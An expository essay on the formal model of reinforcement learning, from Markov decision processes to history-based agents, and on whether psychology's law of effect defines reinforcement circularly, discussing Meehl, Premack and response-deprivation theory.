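# The formal model of reinforcement learning and whether it defines learning without circularity

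## The agent, the environment and what passes between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from the consequences of one's own actions. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment reacts, and the agent receives an observation of the resulting situation and a number called the reward. The reward is the agent's only feedback on its choice, and nobody tells it which action would have been right. Its score is the total reward over time.

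The scheme is very general. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys uses in games, robotics, advertising and public health. One case is a phone app that repeatedly decides whether to send someone a health prompt. The app observes things like heart rate or reported stress, its action is to send the prompt or not, and the reward can be a measure of health that the designers want to raise.

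Psychologists used the word "reinforcement" before there were computers. In psychology, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. The law of effect, which holds that rewarded acts tend to recur, drew an objection that the modern field still faces. If reward is whatever strengthens behaviour, and learning is the strengthening of behaviour by reward, the two terms seem to be defined only by each other. Whether the mathematical model avoids this circularity depends on exactly what the model contains.

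### A box with two levers

A box with two levers is enough of an example for most purposes. Each pull of the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The box always looks the same, and no pull affects a later one.

Anyone who knew these numbers would always pull right, but the agent does not know them. This ignorance is part of the set-up in *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook. The agent starts with a list of the possible states and actions, but does not know what the actions do or how it earns reward.

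### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's best-known textbook, describe it as a loop over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. The interaction leaves a trail:

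S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

(Gazi and colleagues give the reward the same index as the action. Both habits are common.)

Formally an MDP is a list of five things, which *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, sets out in the usual way. Written as a tuple it is (S, A, P, r, γ), where:

- S is the set of states. A state is a summary of the situation that, together with the next action, fixes the probabilities of everything that follows.
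- A is the set of actions.
- P is the transition function. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, if the present state is s and the agent does a.
- r is the reward function. r(s, a) is the reward to expect from doing a in s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Sutton and Barto prefer to combine P and r in a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of getting next state s′ and reward r together. Summing p over all rewards gives P, and the expected reward under p is r(s, a).

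"Markov" refers to a condition in the definition of a state: given the present state and action, earlier events make no further difference to what happens next. Sutton and Barto read this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. If the right lever jammed after three right pulls in a row, the look of the box would no longer be a state in this sense, and the state would also have to include the count of recent right pulls. How to choose states well and where to draw the line between agent and environment are matters of judgement that must be settled before the tuple is defined.

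In this notation, the two-lever box is about as small as an MDP can be, with one state, s, and two actions, left and right. Both actions lead back to s with probability 1. The expected rewards are r(s, right) = 0.8 and r(s, left) = 0.2. In the finer notation, p(s, 1 | s, right) = 0.8 and p(s, 0 | s, right) = 0.2, with these two probabilities swapped for left. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Actions bring rewards but never change the state, so researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

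The agent's aim concerns the whole stream of rewards from now on. The return is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The return can be a plain sum of rewards when the task has a natural end, like a game of chess. In a task without one, that sum can grow without limit, but discounting keeps it finite as long as the rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, the agent counts only the next reward.

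Discounting is less arbitrary when read as a chance that the task ends. Poole and Mackworth point out that a discount of 0.9 amounts to a 0.1 chance, at each step, that the agent leaves the game. Gazi and colleagues similarly treat the discounted problem as a softened version of a fixed-length task, with an effective length of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.9, the box would be taken away after ten pulls on average.

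A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it is usually a function π(a | s), the probability of doing a in state s. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect on starting there and following the policy from then on. Since the return at one step is the next reward plus γ times the return after that, values obey an equation of their own, the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)], summed over all a, s′ and r.

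For the policy "always right", this equation becomes v = 0.8 + 0.9v, so v = 8. "Always left" has value 2. A single action followed by a policy also has a value. Pulling left once and then right forever has an expected return of 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, which is 0.6 less than 8 because the first pull has an expected reward of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. Gazi and colleagues note that in a discounted MDP an optimal policy needs to depend only on the current state and doesn't need to change over time, while in a task of fixed length the best action can depend on how many steps remain. For the box, the optimal policy is "always right".

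The MDP tuple describes a task but does not define learning, and none of its five members is an agent. A policy is one fixed way of doing the task. Poole and Mackworth add ignorance as a condition on what the agent starts with, but they state this condition in words alongside the mathematics.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Often the agent can observe only part of the environment's state. The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding two members to the tuple, giving (S, A, P, r, O, Z, γ). O is the set of possible observations, and Z gives the probability of each observation in each state. The environment still moves from state to state by the same kind of rule, but the states are hidden from the agent. The letters vary between authors. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, uses Z for the set and O for the function, which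 it describes as capturing errors and noise in measurement and perception.

The difference appears if, before the first pull, someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight to decide which lever will be the good one. The box then has two hidden states, "right is good" and "left is good", and looks the same in both. The agent can have only a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, starting at one half each. If the agent pulls right and the box pays, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "right is good" to 0.8, and a second paying pull raises it to about 0.94. The review describes the solution of a POMDP as a policy that maps beliefs to actions.

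The coin-toss box and the original box can be very similar for an agent that starts out ignorant, but their descriptions differ. In the original, the 0.8 belongs to the right lever by definition and any doubt the agent has about it is outside the model, whereas the coin-toss version represents that doubt within the model as probabilities.

### Agent and environment as functions of the history

A more general form drops states altogether. The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, and both parties become functions of it. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, begin with an interface, which is just a set of actions (at least two) and a set of observations (at least one). With H for the set of all finite histories and Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over X, they define:

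- an environment as a function e: H × A → Δ(O), from a history and an action to probabilities of what the agent receives next;
- an agent as a function λ: H → Δ(A), from a history to probabilities of actions.

Where to put the reward in the model is partly a matter of taste. Abel and colleagues compute it from the action and the observation, and leave open whether this happens inside or outside the agent. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) follows the school of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and has the environment send a percept, which is a pair of an observation and a reward. The pair is easier to keep track of, so in this report the environment gives probabilities for observation and reward together.

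In the two-lever box, the actions are left and right, the observation is always the same blank, and the reward is 0 or 1. The environment is formally a function of the history h, but here the probability of reward depends only on the current action. For every h, e(reward 1 | h, right) = 0.8 and e(reward 1 | h, left) = 0.2.

In the coin-toss box, the probability that right pays depends on the history. With an empty history it is 0.5. After one right pull that paid it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and after two it is about 0.76. This description uses the history in place of the hidden coin. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the general point that an environment can be arbitrarily complicated inside, because the agent receives only a stream of observations, and a designer can treat each one as a random draw that depends on the history and the latest action.

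An agent and an environment together determine the probability of every history. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, writes this probability as a product with one factor for each action and one for each percept. Suppose an agent chooses each pull by tossing a fair coin. The history "right, paid; left, did not pay; right, paid" then has probability (0.5 × 0.8)³, or 0.064, because each action has probability 0.5 and each percept 0.8. For an agent that always pulls right, the same history has probability zero because it includes a left pull.

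The MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state and nothing before it matters. To turn an MDP into a history-based environment, let the history open with the starting state and set

e(s′, r | h, a) = p(s′, r | s, a), where s is the last state in h.

A policy π becomes the agent λ(a | h) = π(a | s) in the same way. For a POMDP, one averages over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the history, as in the calculations for the coin-toss box. Majeed places no restriction on the two functions and remarks that standard reinforcement learning usually makes them depend only on the last percept.

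Conversely, Gazi and colleagues observe that every environment becomes an MDP if the whole history is called the state. The set of states may then be far too large to use, and since a history only ever grows, the agent is never in the same state twice. So the two forms can describe the same worlds, but they differ in what counts as a single policy, which matters for the definition of learning.

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) acknowledges that the history-based definition of an agent ignores all the mechanisms that might produce the behaviour. A neural network in training, a lookup table and a person with a notebook are the same agent if they give actions the same probabilities after the same histories. Abel and colleagues accept that this leaves no real distinction between an agent and a policy. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) shows that an environment also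 satisfies the definition of an agent if actions and observations swap names. The reward still distinguishes the two, because it scores only the agent.

### An interaction and a score

In the original box, a win-stay agent pulls the right lever first, repeats a lever that has just given a reward, and switches after a 0. A counting agent alternates the levers for twenty pulls, starting with the right, then keeps to the lever that gave a reward more often, or to the right lever if they tie.

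| Agent | Long-run average reward per pull | Expected discounted return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Counting | just under 0.80 | 5.5 |
| Win-stay | 0.68 | 6.9 |
| Coin-tossing | 0.50 | 5.0 |

The counting agent beats the win-stay agent on the first measure and loses to it on the second. With a discount of 0.9 the game lasts ten pulls on average, but the counting agent needs twenty pulls for exploring. Abel and colleagues leave the choice of measure open for reasons like this. They define a reinforcement learning problem as an environment, a measure of performance and a set of available agents, and its solution as the agents in the set that score highest. They describe this as the problem an agent's designer faces.

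The agent with the highest score in the table, "always right", ignores everything that happens to it. Most people would say that the counting agent learns and "always right" does not, but this difference cannot be determined from the scores. The same problem arises outside toy examples. Gazi and colleagues discuss a system that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its makers trained it in simulation and then raced it as a fixed controller, with no further updates. During the race it fully meets the model's definition of an agent and performs very well, but its score cannot establish whether it is learning. Sutton and Barto place learning in the methods, which specify how experience changes the agent's policy. These methods are not among the five members of the tuple.

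So the model specifies an interaction and a score. This does not yet settle whether it also defines learning, or whether it can do so without circularity. "Circular" is used loosely in these arguments, for at least four different complaints.

A circular definition uses the term it defines, either directly or through other definitions. *When Are Circular Definitions a Problem?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a landlord who says that a big dog is any dog that isn't small, and a small dog is any dog that isn't big. The post argues that the harm lies in the missing information. The two statements are equivalent, so any dog could be big. Two equations that define x in terms of y and y in terms of x are just as circular, but they may have exactly one solution. The Bellman equation for the box, v = 0.8 + 0.9v, has v on both sides, and only 8 satisfies it. Without the rewards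 and the discounting, it becomes v = v, which every number satisfies.

Philosophers use a similar test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a definition should fix the use of its term. Definitions that build up step by step, such as m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m for powers, pass because they are circular only in how they are written. Even a definition whose circularity no rewriting can remove may settle most cases. The entry's example is a predicate that applies to Socrates, to Plato if it applies to Plato, to Aristotle if it does not apply to Aristotle, and to no one else. Only the cases of Plato and Aristotle remain undecided. So a critic who finds the word "learning" inside a definition of reward still has to identify the cases that the definition leaves open.

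A circular proof lacks independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from Descartes, in which someone believes the Bible because it is the word of God, and believes in God because the Bible says that he exists. It notes that each belief has only the other to support it. Suppose the box gives a pigeon grain, and the pigeon pulls right more and more often. Someone explains that it does so because grain is a reward for pigeons and, when asked how they know that, points to the extra pulls. "Reward" may have a perfectly clear meaning here, but they have no evidence that grain is a reward apart from the pulls they are trying to explain.

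A definition can also be empty without being circular, if every case satisfies it and it therefore distinguishes nothing. Suppose we call an agent a learner whenever its actions are some function of its history. All four agents in the table then qualify, including the one that tosses a coin, because a function need not depend on its input.

The last complaint is that a definition depends on an arbitrary choice, as whether a village is "an hour away" depends on whether one walks or drives. Whether the win-stay agent ever changes its policy depends on the notation. In the MDP notation the box has a single state, so a policy is one number, the probability of pulling right, and for this agent the number jumps between 1 and 0 as the rewards come in. In the history notation the same agent follows one function from the first pull to the last, so its policy never changes. Both descriptions are correct.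 Dependence on a choice need not be a defect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even the logicians' tests for a good definition give results relative to the language one starts from. But anyone who calls the win-stay agent a learner because its policy changes needs to justify defining a policy as the MDP notation does.

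## The psychologists' dispute: is reinforcement defined by its own effect?

Psychologists disagreed for decades about explanations like "the pigeon pulls right because grain is a reward." Edward Thorndike named the law of effect early in the twentieth century and spent a long career testing it, but the idea was older. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, traces it to Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, who held that pleasure establishes successful movements and pain eliminates unsuccessful ones. Spencer assumed that natural selection had made beneficial things pleasant, so an animal that repeated what felt good would mostly do what was good for it.

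In Thorndike's version of the law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so are more likely to recur when it does. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike wanted to state the law without referring to feelings, so he defined satisfaction by what the animal does. A satisfying state of affairs is one "which the animal does nothing to avoid" and which it often acts to reach or keep, while a discomforting state is one it avoids and abandons.

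Postman thought that this removed the hedonism but created a new difficulty. An unkind critic, he wrote, could reword the definition as "The animal does what it does because it does it." He admitted that the joke was not entirely fair, but he saw a real danger behind it. Usually only a learning experiment can fully settle whether a state of affairs is satisfying, and someone who finds out that way cannot then cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to find out any other way. They assumed that hearing the word "Right" or winning a little money satisfied the people they tested.

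That complaint is about missing independent evidence, but Postman also thought the law of effect was empty. He thought that without pleasure, or some other independent mark of a satisfier, the law amounted to the claim that the result of a response somehow influences later responses, which he called a truism.

B. F. Skinner had already dismissed the problem in two sentences in 1938. He defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to produce the change in behaviour. "There is no circularity about this", he wrote, because some stimuli turn out to produce the change and others do not, and they can be sorted accordingly. This is a sound defence of the sorting, since the class includes some stimuli and excludes others. But if grain belongs to the class only because this pigeon's pulls increased, its membership cannot explain why they increased, and Skinner did not address that objection there.

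In 1948, Ernest Hilgard offered a different defence, closer to Thorndike's own words. He argued that Thorndike's definitions are not circular, because they specify satisfying states without mentioning the responses those states are supposed to strengthen. An experimenter could put grain in an open dish, see whether the pigeon goes to it and stays there, and only then test whether grain strengthens lever-pulling. The first result does not imply the second. The weak point of this defence is that going to the dish may itself be a habit that grain has strengthened.

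### Meehl's Martian

Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) quotes all these positions and then works out at length what Skinner had treated briefly. Meehl distinguishes circular definitions from circular proofs and finds neither in the law. He first tries defining a reinforcing stimulus as one that increases the later strength of the responses just before it. "Stimulus", "response", "strength" and "increase" may be hard to define, but their definitions don't require the idea of reinforcement. As for proof, psychologists on both sides were still running experiments to test the law, which would have been pointless if either side had treated it as true by definition.

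Meehl admits that this leaves people uncomfortable, because it seems to mean that every case of learning must involve a reinforcer and that no experiment could ever find learning without one. Whenever an animal acts, something follows, if only the feeling of its own muscles moving. If the act then becomes more frequent, whatever followed it was, by definition, a reinforcer.

It would be simpler to define reinforcers without mentioning learning, and he considers three ways to do so. A definition based on pleasure doesn't work for rats, or for human motives that people cannot put into words. A list of physical properties would have to come from examining things already known to be reinforcers, which leaves unexplained how those were identified. A definition based on reducing a drive such as hunger would depend on inner events that were largely unknown in 1950. So he returns to behaviour, starting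 with an observer who has no preconceptions.

A Martian who has never felt a need or a satisfaction watches a rat in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. At first the rat turns each way about equally often, but after many runs it turns right nearly every time. The Martian wonders whether something that follows a right turn is responsible, and lists the candidates. After turning right, the rat is nearer a green wall, the North Pole, and a dynamo on the other side of the campus. Its body is twisted to the right, and it is in a wooden box with knots in the wood, in front of a cup of sunflower seeds.

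The Martian varies these one at a time with a series of rats. Changing the first five, within wide limits, makes no difference. Without the seeds or a replacement, no preference develops. The seeds also work much better on rats that have not eaten for some time, so the description has to include the feeding schedule. The result is a specific law, for example that sunflower seeds after a right turn in this maze make right turns more frequent in a rat that has not eaten for 23 hours. Meehl calls the seeds a situational reinforcer, a stimulus that appears in at least one law of this kind. Although the name is a convention, the law is an empirical finding that could have been false.

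The next step is to test whether the seeds strengthen other responses. Hungry rats will also press levers, pull chains, roll marbles and gnaw through paper for food. If the seeds strengthen every response the rat can learn, they are a trans-situational reinforcer. A response is learnable if experience of any sort can strengthen it, so the definition of "learnable" does not rely on reinforcement.

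From here Meehl reaches two general laws.

- The Weak Law of Effect: all reinforcers are trans-situational. One counterexample would refute it, namely a stimulus that strengthens one response but fails to strengthen another that the animal is known to be able to learn.
- The Strong Law of Effect: every increase in strength through learning requires a trans-situational reinforcer. To refute it, one would show a case of learning with no such reinforcer present, or show that the same learning happens equally well after the reinforcer is taken away.

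Given the Weak Law, the explanation of the pigeon's behaviour looks quite ordinary. Somebody has already found that grain strengthens key-pecking in hungry pigeons. The box gives grain for right pulls, and right pulls increase. Meehl compares this to explaining a patient's symptoms by the tuberculosis bacillus, or explaining why a door keeps closing by the spring on its other side. Neither explanation is very deep, but each is supported by evidence from outside the case it explains.

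Meehl compares reinforcement to force to explain why we shouldn't expect to work out from the definition alone which things will reinforce. Force can be defined as mass times acceleration, and the physicist Ernst Mach showed how to do this without circularity, by first defining the ratio of two masses through the accelerations the bodies give each other, with no mention of force. But Newton could not have worked out from that definition that a wire carrying a current would turn a compass needle, which Ørsted had to discover. Meehl thinks that if a physicist at a séance saw tumblers float off the table and became convinced that it was genuine, the physicist would conclude that an unknown kind of force was acting, not that something had accelerated without a force.

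The comparison is a good one, but it implies that "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" has no content of its own. If force is defined as mass times acceleration, that equation cannot be false, and the content of mechanics is in the particular laws for springs, gravity and currents. In the same way, the content of reinforcement theory is in the particular law about the seeds and in Meehl's two generalisations.

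The generalisations also have weaknesses. Meehl excuses failures where a stronger response interferes. For example, a very hungry cat will probably never learn to carry a piece of liver across the room and leave it in a box, because it will eat the liver. This excuse is reasonable as long as the interfering response can be identified, as it can with the cat. The Strong Law leaves more room for such excuses. Meehl imagines a rat that comes to turn right although no external consequence makes any difference, and suggests that turning right might then be reinforcing in itself. He insists that this could be tested, for example by cutting off the sensations of turning, but a defender who did not test it could use the same idea to explain away any result. He concedes that the Strong Law, as he states it, would be hard to refute because it mentions no amounts or times. It is even compatible with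 the experiments on latent learning, in which rats seem to learn a maze before they get any food there.

By 1978 the literature contained a further objection, that trans-situationality has no crucial bearing on circularity. This seems right. Suppose that grain strengthened right pulls in this one box and had no effect anywhere else. Someone who established this with ten pigeons on Monday could still use it on Tuesday to explain the behaviour of an eleventh. The explanation would be narrow, but it would not be circular, because the evidence for it was gathered before the case it explains and independently of it. Generality only makes the law more useful, so explanations of this kind would still not be circular if the Weak Law turned out to be false.

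### Premack's monkeys

David Premack soon raised a problem for the Weak Law. He proposed that a reinforcer is the chance to do something, not a special kind of stimulus, and that of any two activities, the one an animal does more when left alone will reinforce the one it does less. If a child plays more than it reads, letting it play after reading should increase reading, but letting it read after playing should not increase play. One measures what the animal does freely and makes the prediction before any learning experiment begins, as Postman had asked.

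It also conflicts with Meehl. If three activities A, B and C are ordered from most to least frequent, B should reinforce C but not A, so B doesn't fit the traditional division into things that are reinforcers and things that are not. A and C seem to fit it, because A should reinforce both of the others and C should reinforce neither.

Premack, in *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* (1963), tested this with four Cebus monkeys, which always had food and water available. Each activity was operating one of four metal devices fixed to the front of the cage: a plunger, a door, a plain lever and a lever that moved horizontally. Premack first gave each monkey each device alone for eight one-hour sessions. He then offered the devices in pairs, with both unlocked, to see whether choice changed the order of preference. In the last stage he locked one device of each pair, and operating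 the free one unlocked the other for a single use.

One monkey, Chicko, strongly preferred some devices to others. When given one device at a time, he worked the horizontal lever an average of 543 times an hour, the door 382 times, the plain lever 270 and the plunger 78. The following are his results when one device unlocked another.

| Device he had to work | Device it unlocked | Uses per session of the first device, alone | Uses per session when it unlocked the second |
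|---|---|---|---|
| Plunger | Horizontal lever | 78 | 243 |
| Plunger | Door | 78 | 214 |
| Plunger | Plain lever | 78 | 246 |
| Plain lever | Horizontal lever | 270 | 342 |
| Door | Horizontal lever | 382 | 467 |
| Plain lever | Door | 270 | 245 |
| Horizontal lever | Plunger | 543 | 382 |
| Door | Plunger | 382 | 298 |
| Horizontal lever | Door | 543 | 424 |

Premack expected an increase in the first five rows and got one in all five. After he removed the second device, Chicko still worked the plunger and the plain lever more than at the start, but not the door. The decreases in the last four rows are weaker evidence, because the early sessions with any one device were 96 hours apart and the later ones only 24, and monkeys handle a device less when they had it the day before. The increases are more impressive than they look because they occurred despite this effect.

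The door reinforced the plunger but not the horizontal lever, so whether it counts as a reinforcer depends on the response. Premack took this as evidence against Meehl's Weak Law, and remarked that the law may have succeeded until then because nobody had tested it. Strictly, Meehl's condition also requires that the animal be able to learn the response that fails to grow stronger, and nothing in this experiment increased Chicko's use of the horizontal lever. A hungry monkey would very probably work it harder for food, but Premack's monkeys were not hungry and he did not try this.

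The other three monkeys also added little support. Willy had hardly any preferences and showed no reinforcement, as the principle implies, but this is weak evidence because a prediction of no effect is easy to get right. Bimbo showed one clear increase and Gimbel two weak ones. The principle also plainly failed in one of Gimbel's tests. He worked the horizontal lever 424 times an hour and the plunger 131 times, yet when the plunger unlocked the lever, his use of the plunger dropped to 82.

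Other evidence for the principle came from rats. Eisenberger et al. (1967) describe an earlier study in which Premack made the same rats more inclined to run than to drink at one time, and the reverse at another. Each time, the more probable activity reinforced the less probable one. Meehl could have accepted that result, since his laws always included a schedule of feeding or drinking. The monkey result is harder for him to accept because the door both reinforced and failed to reinforce the same monkey's behavior under the same feeding conditions.

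### Response deprivation

Premack nearly always used the same exchange rate, with one unit of the first activity buying one unit of the second. William Timberlake and James Allison argued in 1974 that the exchange rate was the important thing. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, set out the theory and its later development. As in Premack's method, one first measures how much of each activity the animal does when both are free. Call these amounts Oᵢ for the activity that it will have to perform and O꜀ for the one that it will get in return. A schedule then demands an amount I of the first for every amount C of the second. The theory predicts that the first activity will increase if

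I / C > Oᵢ / O꜀.

The inequality means that the animal would get less than its usual amount of the second activity if it kept doing the first at its usual rate. Timberlake and Allison called this shortfall response deprivation. If the inequality is reversed and the animal has to take the extra amount of the second activity, the first activity should decrease.

Suppose a child with an hour to spend colours for 30 minutes and does arithmetic for 10. The ratio Oᵢ / O꜀ is 3. Now the teacher allows one minute of arithmetic for every six minutes of colouring. If the child still coloured for 30 minutes, the child would get only 5 minutes of arithmetic instead of 10. So the child should colour more to get more arithmetic, even though colouring is the preferred activity. Premack's principle implies the opposite. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that a team led by Edward Konarski ran almost exactly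 this experiment with schoolchildren in 1980. The children coloured much more than they did arithmetic when both were freely available, and when the schedule rationed arithmetic, they coloured more to get it.

Premack's principle is a special case of this theory. With a one-to-one exchange, I / C is 1, and the inequality holds exactly when the animal does less of the first activity than of the second. The theory also suggests an experiment that Premack did not run. When the horizontal lever and the door were both free, Chicko worked the lever 459 times a session and the door 274 times, a ratio of about 1.7. Under a one-to-one exchange, his usual lever pulling gave him at least as much use of the door as he had when it was free, and the door did not reinforce the lever. If each use of the door had required two pulls, his usual 459 pulls would have given him only 229 uses, fewer than his usual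 274. The theory predicts that the door would then have reinforced the lever, even though only the exchange rate had changed.

So reinforcement comes from a mismatch between a schedule and what the animal would otherwise do, and neither grain nor any other thing is a reinforcer on its own. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan cite an experiment in which rats ran more when the schedule restricted eating and ate more when it restricted running, although the experimenters kept them equally hungry overall. In another, by Premack, thirsty rats had to run to drink, but at the same ratio of running to drinking that they chose when free. They did not run more, although a drink regularly followed running.

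Timberlake is reviewing his own theory here, and he and his co-author are a little hard on rival theories. They attribute to Meehl the assumption that reinforcement needs long deprivation beforehand, but Meehl had allowed for reinforcers, such as switching off a light, that might work under almost any conditions that keep the animal alive. Still, their evidence on the exchange rate is better than any offered for the rival theories.

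The difficulty with the theory is the baseline, which takes time to measure, has to be stable, and applies only to the circumstances in which someone measured it. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan acknowledge that people who use these methods in classrooms and clinics often just guess it. The theory also takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't explain why a child colours for 30 minutes rather than 5. And the method needs a second activity that the animal can do freely. Grain provides one, since pigeons eat it, but a bare number sent to a computer program does not.

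### Reinforcers as predictors of fitness

The most recent attempt returns to Spencer's account but keeps only the benefit, without the pleasure. Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, define a reinforcer by its statistical connection with evolutionary fitness. If food has tended to go with survival, then food is a reinforcer, and we can establish this without watching an animal learn.

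They begin with the Price equation, a general description of natural selection published by George Price in the early 1970s. Let b be some measurable trait and w an individual's fitness, meaning its contribution to the future population. Then the change in the average trait from one generation to the next satisfies

w̄ Δb̄ = Cov(w, b) + E(w Δb).

Here w̄ and b̄ are population averages, E is an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of one quantity go with high values of the other. The first term is the effect of selection. For example, if long-necked giraffes leave more offspring, necks get longer on average. The second term covers every change between parents and their own offspring.

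For learning, Borgstede and Eggert treat an animal that survives as its own offspring. The trait b becomes the share of time that it spends on some behaviour, and w Δb, the quantity inside the second term, becomes the change within one animal. They apply the Price equation again to this change, this time across episodes in the animal's life. An animal has no direct way to detect its fitness, so they replace fitness by something that predicts it, such as food, and call this predictor p. The result is the covariance-based law of effect:

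w Δb = β Cov(p, b) + δ.

β is how much fitness rises, on average, with each unit of p. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, a later paper from the same line of work, calls it the reinforcing power of p. The last term, δ, includes every influence on the change other than this selection.

In four sessions, an imaginary pigeon spends 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of its time pecking a key, and gets 2, 4, 6 and 8 grains. The covariance between grains and the share of time spent pecking is 0.5. If each grain adds 0.01 to the pigeon's fitness, which is otherwise close to 1, selection should raise the share of time spent pecking by 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. If the grain had come regardless of pecking, the covariance would be zero and so would the effect. Both would also be zero if the pigeon had pecked equally in all four sessions, since selection requires variation.

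Borgstede and Eggert use the law to derive several known findings, including response deprivation. De Haan and Simon (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, explain how it accounts for another, blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light later added to the tone. Because the light always comes with the tone, it predicts nothing about food that the tone did not already predict. De Haan and Simon also see an advantage in dropping "response strength". If strength is a hidden property that we infer from how often a pigeon pecks, we explain nothing by saying that the pigeon pecks often because the response is strong.

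A year earlier, *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* (2020) had equated the value of spending a little more time on a behaviour with the expected effect of that extra time on fitness. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* later extended the theory by letting the members of a population differ, for instance in age or sex, and weighting the effects on fitness accordingly. Borgstede and Luque (2021), in *The Covariance Based Law of Effect*, argue that the law is a fundamental principle of behaviour.

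The equation may be fundamental, but it does not predict how behaviour will change. If the made-up pigeon's pecking had risen by ten percentage points instead of half a point, δ would be 0.095 and the equation would hold. If pecking had fallen by ten points, δ would be −0.105 and the equation would still hold. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* says that, given its definitions, the law "states a mathematical truth", and that applying it to any real case requires further laws and conditions. Even the account of blocking needs an assumption that the equation does not supply, namely that an animal's behaviour follows what each stimulus adds to the prediction.

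The predictions therefore have to come from a claim about which events predict fitness, together with some limit on δ. That claim is easy to make in advance for food, water and electric shocks. It is much harder to make for Chicko, who had all the food he wanted but worked a plunger hundreds of times to get at a lever that did nothing. Handling objects may have helped his ancestors find food, but if the only evidence for this is that monkeys will work for the chance to handle objects, Postman's objection applies again, with "predicts fitness" in place of "satisfying".

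### Which complaint survives

The charge of circular definition fails against all of these theories, because someone who has never heard of reinforcement can understand "a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent" and can count pecks to see whether grain is one. Circular evidence is a fault in particular explanations, not in the law. Someone who explains the pigeon's pulls by the grain can avoid this fault by testing beforehand whether grain is a reinforcer.

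The law of effect is still empty, at least in its most general form. If any consequence may turn out to have been the reinforcer, no experiment can count against the law, and Postman was right to call it a truism. The same is true of the covariance-based law until someone specifies what p is. The versions with more content can be refuted. Meehl's Weak Law was probably refuted by an experiment with a monkey and a door, and Premack's principle by one in which children coloured in order to do arithmetic. Response deprivation has done best so far, and it is also the most specific about what to measure.

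Measurement raises the fourth complaint, dependence on a choice, in a mild form. The experimenter has to decide what counts as a single response, whether to use counts or minutes, and which baseline to use. For Chicko's four devices, counts and minutes gave the same order, but the baselines did not quite agree. With one device available at a time, he used the door more than the plain lever, so the door should have reinforced the lever, and it did not. With both free, he had no consistent preference, so that baseline gave no prediction. Premack used the second baseline for a fair reason, which was that a monkey facing one locked device and one free one also faces a pair. But anyone who used the first would have to count that row of the table as a failure.

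## Sutton and Barto: learning to get more of a given reward

Sutton and Barto trace their field to the psychology of trial and error, including Thorndike's law of effect, and to optimal control, a branch of engineering that took shape in the 1950s. In optimal control, an engineer designs a controller to maximise or minimise some measure of a system's behaviour. Richard Bellman, who introduced the MDP, worked on such problems. The engineer chooses the measure before designing the controller. At an oil refinery, the measure might be yield, and the engineer doesn't need to watch a controller at work to know that yield is the goal.

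The textbook treats reward as part of the task, fixed in advance, as the engineers treated yield. In the two-lever box, the coin-tossing agent gets a 1 on about half of its pulls and keeps tossing its coin. These 1s don't strengthen any behavior, so they are not reinforcers in the psychologists' sense, but they are still rewards in Sutton and Barto's sense because the description of the box lists them as rewards. "Agents do more of what brought them reward" is therefore not true by definition. It is true of only some agents, and much of the field's work is building agents that behave this way.

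### What the name covers

Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement learning" to name a problem, a class of methods that work well on it, and the field that studies both. They warn that mixing up the problem and the methods causes a lot of confusion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that cognitive scientists also use the name for the way animals learn to make rewarding choices, and neuroscientists use it for a particular circuit in the brain.

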